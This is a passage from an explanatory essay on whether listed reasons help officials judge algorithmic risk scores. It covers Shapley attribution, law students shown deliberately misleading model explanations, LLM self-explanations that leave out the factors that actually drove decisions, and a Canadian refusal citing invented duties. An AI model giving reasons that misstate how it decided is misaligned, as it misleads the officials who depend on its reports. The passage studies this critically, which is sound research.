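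Listed reasons could make this kind of exemption easier to defend. An agency whose staff see only a score has difficulty arguing that they reviewed anything. If the score comes with three reasons, the agency can claim that the official considered them, whether or not she read them. The European provisions make that argument harder. Article 86 covers decisions based on the system's output even when an official signs them. The passenger ruling requires a documented review against set criteria, and clicking "accept" would not meet that requirement.

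## Whether a short list reports what the model did

Listed reasons, whether on a caseworker's screen or in a refusal letter, are useful only if they produced the score. The caseworker can check the facts on the list, but she has to trust that they affected the score more than anything the software left out. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. A faithful explanation can still accompany a bad score, for example if the model gave far too much weight to a change of address and the list accurately shows this.

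Agencies can produce a list of reasons in three main ways. If the model adds up points, the software can list the inputs that added the most. If the model is too complicated to read, a second program can estimate how much each input contributed, a method called feature attribution. A language model can also write the reasons, either for its own recommendation or for another program's score.

### Reading reasons off a sum

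The simplest risk tools give points for each fact about a person and add them up. Logistic regression, a common statistical model, also adds up a contribution from each fact, but its total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. For both, a complete list of the contributions shows exactly how the tool calculated the score, but an agency that shows only three or four of them can still mislead.

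Suppose the benefit office uses such a model. Every applicant starts from a baseline of −1.5, which is a risk of about 18%. Six facts about one man raise his total, and a seventh, ten years of claims without an overpayment, lowers it by 1.2:

−1.5 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.2 = 0.5

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 62%

If the packet lists the three facts that raised his risk most, the caseworker sees those worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. All three are true and in the right order, but the list omits the largest influence on the score, his clean record. Without that record, his risk score would have been about 85%. If she had seen it on the list, she might have asked whether ten years of honest claims deserved more weight, or checked that the record was really his.

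She would not notice the omission by checking the sum, even if the screen showed the numbers. The baseline and the three listed facts add up to 0.6, a risk of 65%, which is close to the 62% on her screen. The three smaller facts that raised his risk add 1.1 and the clean record subtracts 1.2, so the missing items almost cancel out.

The office could instead list the largest influences on the score, whether they raised or lowered it, which would put the clean record first. That would suit a caseworker who has yet to decide, but not a lender's letter, which only has to explain a refusal.

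### Dividing up an opaque score

In many models, the effect of one factor depends on others. In a model built from hundreds of small decision trees, a change of address may affect the score a lot for people whose income has fallen and hardly at all for others. Such a model contains no single number for "change of address", so another program has to calculate one. One such program, SHAP, produced the reasons in Matschak's experiment with car prices. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members.

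The idea is to reveal the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the score changes when each input arrives. An input's credit is its average change:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only those inputs. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The factorial term is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

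Take a model with two inputs, A for a fall in income and B for a change of address.

| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

If A is added first, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a change of 0.20. If A is added after B, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, a change of 0.40. A's credit is the average of these changes, 0.30. The changes for B are 0.10 and 0.30, so its credit is 0.20. The two credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60, as the method guarantees.

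But a fall in income alone adds 0.20 and a change of address alone adds 0.10, which would bring the score only to 0.40. The remaining 0.20 comes from the combination, and the method splits it equally between the two inputs. The caseworker sees "fall in income, 0.30; change of address, 0.20", with no sign that the model treats the two together as especially suspicious. She might well have objected to that, because someone who loses hours at work may move somewhere cheaper as a result.

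A different model, with scores of 0.10 for neither, 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.60 for both, would produce the same list. In that model, each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If the caseworker then finds that the income figure is wrong and the man's income never fell, the first model's score drops to 0.20 and the second's to 0.30. An office that investigates scores above 0.25 would pay the man under the first model but investigate him under the second, even though both models produced the same list.

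No other way of dividing the credit among the inputs would solve this problem. Ten yes-or-no inputs can combine in 1,024 ways, and a model can give each combination its own score. Ten credits, one for each input, cannot record all of those scores unless the model follows a simple rule, such as adding a fixed amount for each yes.

### One score, several possible lists

To work out what the model would predict without knowing an applicant's income, the program has to substitute another value, usually from a comparison group. The choice of value can change the order of the list. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds for every 1% fall in income and 0.4 for a recent move, and the applicant has recently moved and lost 40% of his income. Compared with a claimant whose income didn't change and who hadn't moved, his fall in income contributes 0.8 and his move 0.4. Compared with someone who hadn't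 moved but whose income fell by 35%, as might be typical of people asking for help with rent, his fall in income contributes only 0.1, and the move becomes the first reason listed.

Both lists are correct. One explains why he scores higher than claimants in general, and the other why he scores higher than people in a similar position. A caseworker can't tell which list she is reading unless she knows which comparison the software made.

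Inputs that usually change together cause another problem. Suppose the model receives both the applicant's income and his working hours. If the program changes only one, it tests the model on rare cases, such as someone who works the same hours for 40% less pay. The training data contains few such cases, so the model's scores for them may be poor. If the program changes both together, it may attribute part of the score to working hours even if the model doesn't use them.

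Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match every one of a model's decisions and still name an input the model never used. If two inputs always have the same value and the model uses only the second, an explanation that mentions only the first will match every decision. Developers often judge explanations by this kind of match, which they call fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani also warn that several explanations with high fidelity can look quite different from one another, and that a small change in the data can alter an explanation considerably.

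Methods for attributing a score to its inputs can disagree about the same model and the same person. Suppose two registers both show that a man has a job he did not declare. Either record alone raises his score by 0.50, but having both raises it no further. A recent move adds 0.10. The Shapley method gives each record 0.25 and the move 0.10. A simpler method removes one input at a time and measures how far the score falls. It gives each record zero, because the other record is still there, and lists the move first. This correctly shows that correcting one register would not change the score, but a caseworker would not learn from the list that the undeclared job raised the score more than the move did.

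A factor can raise a risk score without causing the outcome the score predicts. For example, "change of address" may raise a claimant's score because past claimants who moved were overpaid more often. Moving may have caused those overpayments, but many of those people may have just changed jobs, or the office may have been slow to update its records. A caseworker who mistakes the factor for a cause may suspect a claimant of wrongdoing merely because he moved, as those past claimants did.

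### Explanations designed to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They showed 47 law students the 37 kinds of fact recorded about some 32,000 American defendants released on bail, and asked which of these facts a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students' top choices were earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and they most wanted the model to leave out race and gender.

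The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some students the model itself. Others saw one of three explanations, each matching the model's decisions in 97 to 99% of cases. Forty-one students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
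|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not keep students from being misled. In a separate test, six students could ask for different explanations, including one broken down by race or gender, and only one trusted the model.

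The students judged a whole system rather than a single defendant, and the researchers set out to deceive them. An agency might never intend to deceive anyone, but a designer who removed puzzling or sensitive factors from a caseworker's screen to avoid awkward questions would mislead the caseworker in much the same way. High fidelity would not reveal the omission.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

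If a language model rewrites a computed list as prose, the prose can at best be as faithful as the list. A model that explains its own recommendation has no such list. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. The explanation may therefore sound plausible without being faithful.

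Researchers usually can't trace the calculation behind a written reason, so they change the question and see whether the model's judgement changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model judges this and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the judgement changes, and should not present it as a reason if the judgement stays the same.

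In its review of earlier work, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that language models did badly on tests of this general kind in 2023 and 2024. One group of researchers showed that details planted in a question could bias a model's written reasoning, and another found that models' explanations of their own answers had low faithfulness.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) studied language models' decisions on immigration. When asked about gender, the models answered that it should not influence such decisions, but their choices between applicants slightly favoured women. This is limited evidence about case-by-case reasons, because the answers stated a general principle and the models included GPT-3.5, which was already old at the time. Still, an official who relied on that principle would have been wrong about how the models chose.

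*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to search for such gaps without knowing in advance what to look for. The method varies details in job, loan and university applications, and flags any detail that significantly changes a model's decisions but is largely absent from its written reasoning. It found some such details in the hiring task. An official reading one rejection at a time could not have found them, because each rationale might look sensible and the pattern appears only across many applications.

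The most encouraging result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). If an explanation describes how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. In this study, other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanations. Explanations from every model tested improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations therefore contained real information about the models, but even the best corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

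Larger models may be better at explaining their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain an answer by editing the text so that the answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, found that weak models explained themselves poorly but that size made no consistent difference beyond a modest level of ability.

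The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. A model may be able to identify which edit would reverse its answer and still leave out a reason when it writes a paragraph for an official. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since every test is indirect and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. An agency therefore can't rely on somebody else's benchmark to show that its own software is faithful. It would have to change details in its own kind of cases and check whether the reasons changed accordingly.

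### A Canadian refusal with invented job duties

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. IRCC wrote in its refusal letter that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The letter listed electrical and robotics work, such as assembling circuits and control panels, according to *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), which cites the Toronto Star's report. Adé, who has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, had put none of that work in her application.

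The letter also disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. It added that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not been used "to make or recommend a decision" (extract from the Star's report, posted on Slashdot by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*). When asked about the case, IRCC again said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making (Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026)). Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have made such a decision, and IRCC reopened the file at his request.

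IRCC's rules leave room for confusion. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the department's briefing note for the minister dated 12 February 2026, forbids generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". IRCC later repeated the ban to a journalist for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. But the briefing note also lists creating summaries among the department's uses of generative AI. If an officer decides from a summary, the tool that wrote it has influenced the decision, even if it recommended nothing.

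None of these accounts establishes where the false duties came from. The lawyer believes that the AI invented them, which language models can do, but they might also have come from someone else's file. It is also unclear what the officer saw. If the officer refused her because of those duties, the letter accurately reported the reason for the refusal, but the reason was factually wrong. Anyone who compared the letter with her application could have found the mistake quickly.

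### What wrong explanations do to people

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied people who received right answers with wrong explanations. They recruited 160 Americans online to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. One group had no help. The others saw an AI's answer, which was always correct, either alone, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to things that were in the picture but did not fit the style the AI had named. Afterwards, everybody sorted more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words.

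| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during the task | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, without help | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

During the task, people shown incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people shown correct ones, but not measurably worse than people shown only the answer. The people shown incorrect explanations also described the styles significantly less well than those shown only the answer.

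The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. The results support this only weakly. The gap between 72.5% and 63.3% was not statistically significant (p = .085). Accuracy dropped when the AI's help ended, but it dropped almost as much for people who had seen no explanations, so the wrong explanations are unlikely to have caused most of the drop.

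*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that experiments like this one measure how well people and AI perform together, not whether people understand the model. Wrong explanations may do harm by making people stop trusting good advice. That would fit the results here, since the AI was always right, so anyone who made a mistake during the task had rejected its answer.

A caseworker may have less warning than these participants, who could see that an explanation did not match the building it came with. A list of reasons for a benefit decision can be unfaithful to what the model did even if every fact on it is true and relevant, so the caseworker would have no cause to doubt it.

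### Models simple enough to read

An agency can avoid feature attribution by using a model that people can read. The usual objection is that complicated models predict better. Räz (2025) tested this in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, using Swiss records of about a million spells of unemployment from 2014 to 2019. Each model used 57 facts about a jobseeker to predict whether they would draw benefits in each of their first 12 months out of work.

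Räz compared three opaque models with two readable ones, logistic regression and an explainable boosting machine. Both readable models add up contributions from the inputs, but the boosting machine fits a separate curve for each input instead of using one fixed weight, and it also includes 30 pairs of inputs.

The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

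| Model | Type | 2015 to 2018 | 2019, the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Opaque | 0.770 to 0.775 | 0.762 |
| Gradient boosting | Opaque | 0.767 to 0.772 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | Opaque | 0.749 to 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.761 to 0.768 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.744 to 0.752 | 0.759 |

In the final test, the best opaque model put about 762 of every 1,000 such pairs of people in the right order, and both readable models about 759, so the readable models were only slightly less accurate. The gap had been wider in earlier years, especially for logistic regression, and Räz could not explain why that model improved in 2019. Most of the employment agencies that use opaque models have chosen random forests, which did worse than the explainable boosting machine in every year.

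The readable model also handles combinations of factors better. In the two-factor case, it could list "fall in income together with a change of address" as a separate line, where the caseworker could see it and object.

Switzerland does not use the kind of tool Räz studied, and he did not test how caseworkers would respond to its explanations. Some of the records may also have contained information from after the prediction date, which would make all the models look better than they are. Several of the readable model's curves had sudden spikes that an expert judged to be accidents of the data. A jobseeker whose income was at one of these spikes would have received an accurate explanation of an indefensible score. Because the model was readable, Räz could see the spikes and smooth them, which reduced accuracy slightly.

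People can mistake a factor for a cause even when a model is easy to read. The smoothed curve for insured income, which reflects past pay, rises for incomes above 6,000 francs. Räz suggests that a caseworker might advise jobseekers in that range to lower their income expectations, assuming that expectations follow past pay. But lowering their expectations would not change their past pay, so their scores would stay the same. The model was not built to show whether lower expectations would help them find work.

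Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined an opaque model that a large Dutch city had used to look for welfare fraud. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even if the model had been readable, because they arose in the work before and after the prediction.

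A short list drawn from a readable model can still leave out a clean record. The full model uses 57 inputs and 30 pairs of inputs, so an agency that lists three factors omits nearly all of them. Räz also built much smaller versions. One with only five main inputs had an AUC of just under 0.74, compared with about 0.77 for the full model, which means it would rank roughly 30 more pairs of people in every 1,000 in the wrong order. An office that accepted that loss could show the caseworker almost the whole calculation on one screen.

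## How much reasons add to a bare recommendation

A caseworker who can see almost the whole calculation on one screen may still decide no better than a colleague who sees only the recommendation. Decision theory gives an upper limit on how much the extra information could help her. Anything she learns before deciding counts as a signal, and the limit is how much that signal would improve the decisions of someone who used it perfectly.

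### The most that reasons could be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to AI explanations. The value of a signal V is:

value of V = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ] − maxₐ E( u(a, s) )

E stands for an average. The action a is paying or withholding, and s is whether the office would overpay this applicant, which the caseworker can't yet observe. The payoff u(a, s) is how good action a is given s. The first term is her average payoff if she chooses the best action for each possible signal. The second is her payoff if she has no signal and must treat everyone alike.

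Suppose the office would overpay 30 of 100 applicants, and the caseworker scores a point for each right decision. With no information, she does best by paying everyone, which scores 70. The software recommends withholding payment from 40 applicants. The office would overpay 24 of those 40 and six of the other 60. If she follows the recommendations, she is right to withhold payment from 24 applicants and right to pay 54. She scores 78, so the recommendations are worth eight points.

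If the screen also showed reasons, a caseworker who looked only at the screen would see that the main factor for ten of the 40 flagged applicants is an old closed claim. The office would overpay only three of those ten. If she knew how weak a sign this was, she would pay all ten and get seven right instead of three, which would raise her score by four points to 82.

They would be worth nothing to a perfect reader of the file. The software works out the reasons from the file and the score. Someone who has both, and knows how often each combination of facts ends in an overpayment, has already used everything the reasons could tell her. If R is the first term of the formula, then:

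R(file, recommendation, reasons) = R(file, recommendation)

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that someone who makes perfect use of the case file and the prediction doesn't need any explanation that a program computes from them. By the same argument, that person doesn't need the model's recommendation either if the file contains everything the model used.

The proof applies to perfect readers, so any benefit from a list of reasons must come from the ways real caseworkers fall short of that standard. A caseworker with twenty minutes can't read everything, and a list may send her to the right page. A list can also help her work out which of the facts she knows are already reflected in the score, which a perfect reader would do without it. If "fall in income" is on the list, she can tell that the score reflects the fall but not the employer's letter that explains it, and adjust her view of the risk.

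The proof also assumes that the reader has all the model's inputs. Some tools draw on several public registries. If the caseworker can't open one of them, the list may give her a fact she could not have found, so even a perfect reader could learn from it.

### Checking for room to improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest measuring how much anyone could gain by using the case information perfectly, how much of that gain people miss on their own, and how much they actually gain when they see the explanation. If either of the first two is close to zero, there is little point in running an experiment on the third.

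They recalculated the results of two earlier experiments this way. One was Bansal's study of book and beer reviews. In the other, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with an AI's prediction, sometimes accompanied by highlighted words or similar reviews.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words that influenced the AI | +10 (7 to 13) |
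| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Words that supported the AI's answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Beer reviews | Words that supported the AI's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |

For the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people were not already using. A small pilot without explanations could have shown this in advance.

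In the hotel-review experiment, randomly highlighted words produced about two thirds of the accuracy gain from real highlights (third row), even though they can't help anyone recognise a fake review. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, analysed the same experiment and found that the AI consistently outperformed the people it advised. People also accepted its predictions more often when they saw highlights, including random ones. Anything that made them agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them recognise fake reviews.

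*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a different kind of explanation, one that would describe both how a piece of information affected the AI's prediction and what that information indicates about the outcome beyond what the person's own decisions already reflect.

### A thousand cases

Accuracy and over-reliance can increase together, as in this invented example. An office decides 1,000 cases, each with two options, and its software gives the right advice in 800 of them. Without reasons, officials accept 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With reasons, those shares rise to 92% and 75%.

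| | Without reasons | With reasons | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 680 | 736 | 800 |
| Right advice rejected | 120 | 64 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 760 (76.0%) | 786 (78.6%) | 800 (80.0%) |
| All advice accepted | 80.0% | 88.6% | 100% |

With the reasons, officials follow right advice in 56 more cases but also accept 30 more of the software's mistakes, so the office gets 26 more cases right overall. The office was still better off without the reasons if accepting a mistake does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting right advice (56 ÷ 30).

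The acceptance rate is no better as a guide, because it doesn't show whether officials accepted the right recommendations. Before the office added reasons, officials accepted 80% of the advice, the same share that was right, but they accepted 120 wrong recommendations and rejected 120 right ones.

Officials caught 25% of the software's mistakes when they saw reasons, compared with 40% when they didn't. But when they saw reasons, 44% of their rejections of its recommendations were correct (50 of 114), compared with 40% (80 of 200) when they didn't. An auditor who reviewed only the rejections would conclude that officials' judgement had improved.

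These figures are easier to reconcile as odds. Without reasons, officials accepted right advice 5.7 times for every time they rejected it, and with reasons 11.5 times. For wrong advice, the odds rose from 1.5 to 3. The reasons therefore roughly doubled the odds of acceptance whether the advice was right or wrong, as we would expect if they made officials more likely to accept advice without helping them judge it. The results of the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues were compatible with this pattern.

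### How much people rely, and how well

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the quantity of reliance, meaning the share of advice that people accept, from its quality, meaning how well they choose which advice to accept. Their starting point is an official who can't tell right advice from wrong. If she accepts a share A of advice that is right with probability p, she can expect this accuracy:

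accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

In the invented office, p is 0.8. Officials there accepted 80% of the advice without reasons and 88.6% with them. Accepting advice at random at those rates would have made them right 68% and 73.2% of the time. They were actually right 76.0% and 78.6% of the time, so their own judgement added 8.0 points without reasons and 5.4 points with them. Accepting more advice raised accuracy by 5.2 points, but it also left the officials' judgement fewer chances to matter, which reduced the gain to 2.6 points.

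By the same reasoning, an official who rejects more than 40% of this advice can't do better than the software, however well she chooses. Only 200 recommendations are wrong, so if she rejects 401, at least 201 of those were right.

Whether reasons help also depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose officials keep the same acceptance rates, but the advice is right in only 600 cases. They would get 670 cases right without reasons and 652 with them, so reasons would now make their decisions worse. At these acceptance rates, reasons help only when the advice is right more than about 68% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make persuasive reasons look helpful by choosing a very accurate AI, or harmful by choosing a poor one. Bansal's team partly avoided this problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as its participants.

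Guo, Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for cases where the person and the AI would disagree. They compare people's results with those of a perfect decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice equally often but always in the best cases, and the shortfall is discrimination loss. Reliance loss is what that decision-maker still loses because this rate of acceptance is too high or too low.

They applied this to Bansal's law school questions and found that people accepted the AI's advice more often than they should have, but that correcting the overall rate would have gained them very little. Most of their loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. If this holds for officials, a warning that made them more sceptical of all advice would do little good, because they would also reject more correct advice.

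The analysis probably overstates how much better people could have done, because its main calculation assumes that a perfect decision-maker could know the right answer in each case. The team reached the same conclusion with a more cautious version of the calculation.

In the hotel review experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that telling people the AI's overall accuracy reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting words did. An overall accuracy figure can't show whether the AI is right in a particular case, but it may help people judge when to give their own opinion more weight than the AI's. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use this possibility to dispute Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation has to help people verify the answer.

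### What the pooled experiments found

Several reviews have combined experiments to estimate the average effect of explanations. They report it as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be just under one point, and the improvement in the 1,000-case office would be an effect of 0.26.

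*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) compares AI advice with and without explanations in 11 studies, with 999 observations. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covers 16 studies. The enlarged version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 33, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained and unexplained advice.

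Two other reviews, both by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cover the broader question of whether people do better with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers experiments with generative AI, and AI agents did most of its searching and data extraction. Both test whether the reported effects were larger in experiments with explanations than in experiments without them, which is a less direct comparison.

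| Review | Papers | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice | Effect of AI help compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | No significant difference between experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
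| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 | Larger gains over working alone in experiments with explanations (p = .002) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |

In the first three rows, the last column describes AI advice with explanations. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice itself. In Haag's latest figures, adding reasons contributes roughly a sixth as much as the advice does, and possibly less.

The estimated effect of explanations barely changed between 2022 and 2026, while its interval narrowed until it just excluded zero. The three reviews include some of the same experiments, so their agreement is less reassuring than three independent results would be. They also classify some experiments differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag's group without explanations includes people who saw a confidence score.

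A simple two-group experiment needs about 1,940 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.09. None of the experiments on reasons described earlier was that large, so many would have found "no significant effect" even if reasons helped slightly. However, a benefit this small may not matter to an agency.

The average may also be a poor guide to any particular agency. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a range of −0.59 to 0.74 for the true effect in a new study. On the illustrative scale above, reasons could lower accuracy by six points in one office and raise it by seven in another.

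### Weaker studies and different formats

Haag graded the experiments for risk of bias, considering, for instance, whether researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. The 17 studies at low risk gave an effect of 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14), the 12 with some concerns gave 0.11, and the four at high risk gave 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). Without those four, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

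The differences between the grades were statistically significant, so part of the apparent benefit may come from weak methods. But weaker studies may also differ in their tasks or participants, and four studies is very few. Haag found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished, and removing five unusual results left the estimate at 0.10.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Lists and highlights of influential factors had an effect of 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19), examples of similar cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27), and counterfactual explanations −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). These intervals overlap almost completely, so they are not evidence that only the first kind works. In Haag's 2024 version the order was nearly the reverse, with counterfactuals at 0.17 and influential factors at 0.06.

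The format of an explanation could still affect particular errors. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that gave influential factors, examples or both on 274 people. None of the formats improved reliance compared with unexplained advice, and people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples.

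### Who is better, the person or the software?

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that explanations affected joint performance much less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for three tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. An agency should therefore measure how accurate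 its staff are without the software before it spends money on explanations.

*AutoAnalysis* reports the pooled result most favourable to explanations, in which people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about the kind of risk scores that employment and benefit offices use. On average, people working with generative AI still did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35).

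Recent single experiments also disagree. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not make them more accurate. The researchers had told them that the AI was right 76% of the time, but they stayed far below that level, so their main problem was rejecting good advice.

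### What the averages leave out

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total, but did not combine the results into one estimate. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into verification reduced over-reliance.

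The review included only studies about automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't show how often explanations help in general. It also left out conference papers, including Bansal's experiment, although computer scientists publish much of their research that way.

Very little of the pooled evidence comes from public officials. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024 included doctors, students and online workers. Schemmer's tasks included identifying dog breeds, estimating the fat content of meals and guessing people's incomes, though some participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In *AutoAnalysis*, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the pooled results might understate how much AI could help professionals. The 2024 review found no such difference.

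Most participants also had little chance to learn when the software tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the experiments in the 2024 review and argues that researchers have neglected features that help people learn, such as feedback and practice trials. An official who uses a tool for years might learn which reasons accompany its mistakes, if she finds out how the cases turned out.

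The most serious limitation of the meta-analyses is that they pool overall accuracy, which combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Officials in a second office with the same software could also go from 76.0% to 78.6% correct when they receive reasons, but do so by still accepting 85% of right advice and cutting their acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 47%. A meta-analysis of accuracy would show the same improvement for both offices, although the first now accepts 150 of the software's mistakes and the second only 94.

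## Whether listed reasons expose discrimination or hide it

The wrong recommendations that an office accepts may also mostly affect one group of applicants. Suppose its software wrongly flags foreigners more often than citizens. Supporters of listed reasons expect the list to expose this, because a caseworker who sees "nationality: foreign" among the main factors can object and override the recommendation. Critics expect the list to contain only innocuous factors and so reassure her about a score that is just as biased.

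In the rent case, one of the three factors is a recent change of address. If people who have just arrived in the country move more often than others, the model can give them higher scores even if it has no data on where anyone was born. Researchers call such a factor a proxy. The caseworker can confirm that the man moved, but nothing on her screen connects moving with nationality. Even if the model did use nationality, the shortened list could show a correlated input instead.

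### When people can see that gender counted

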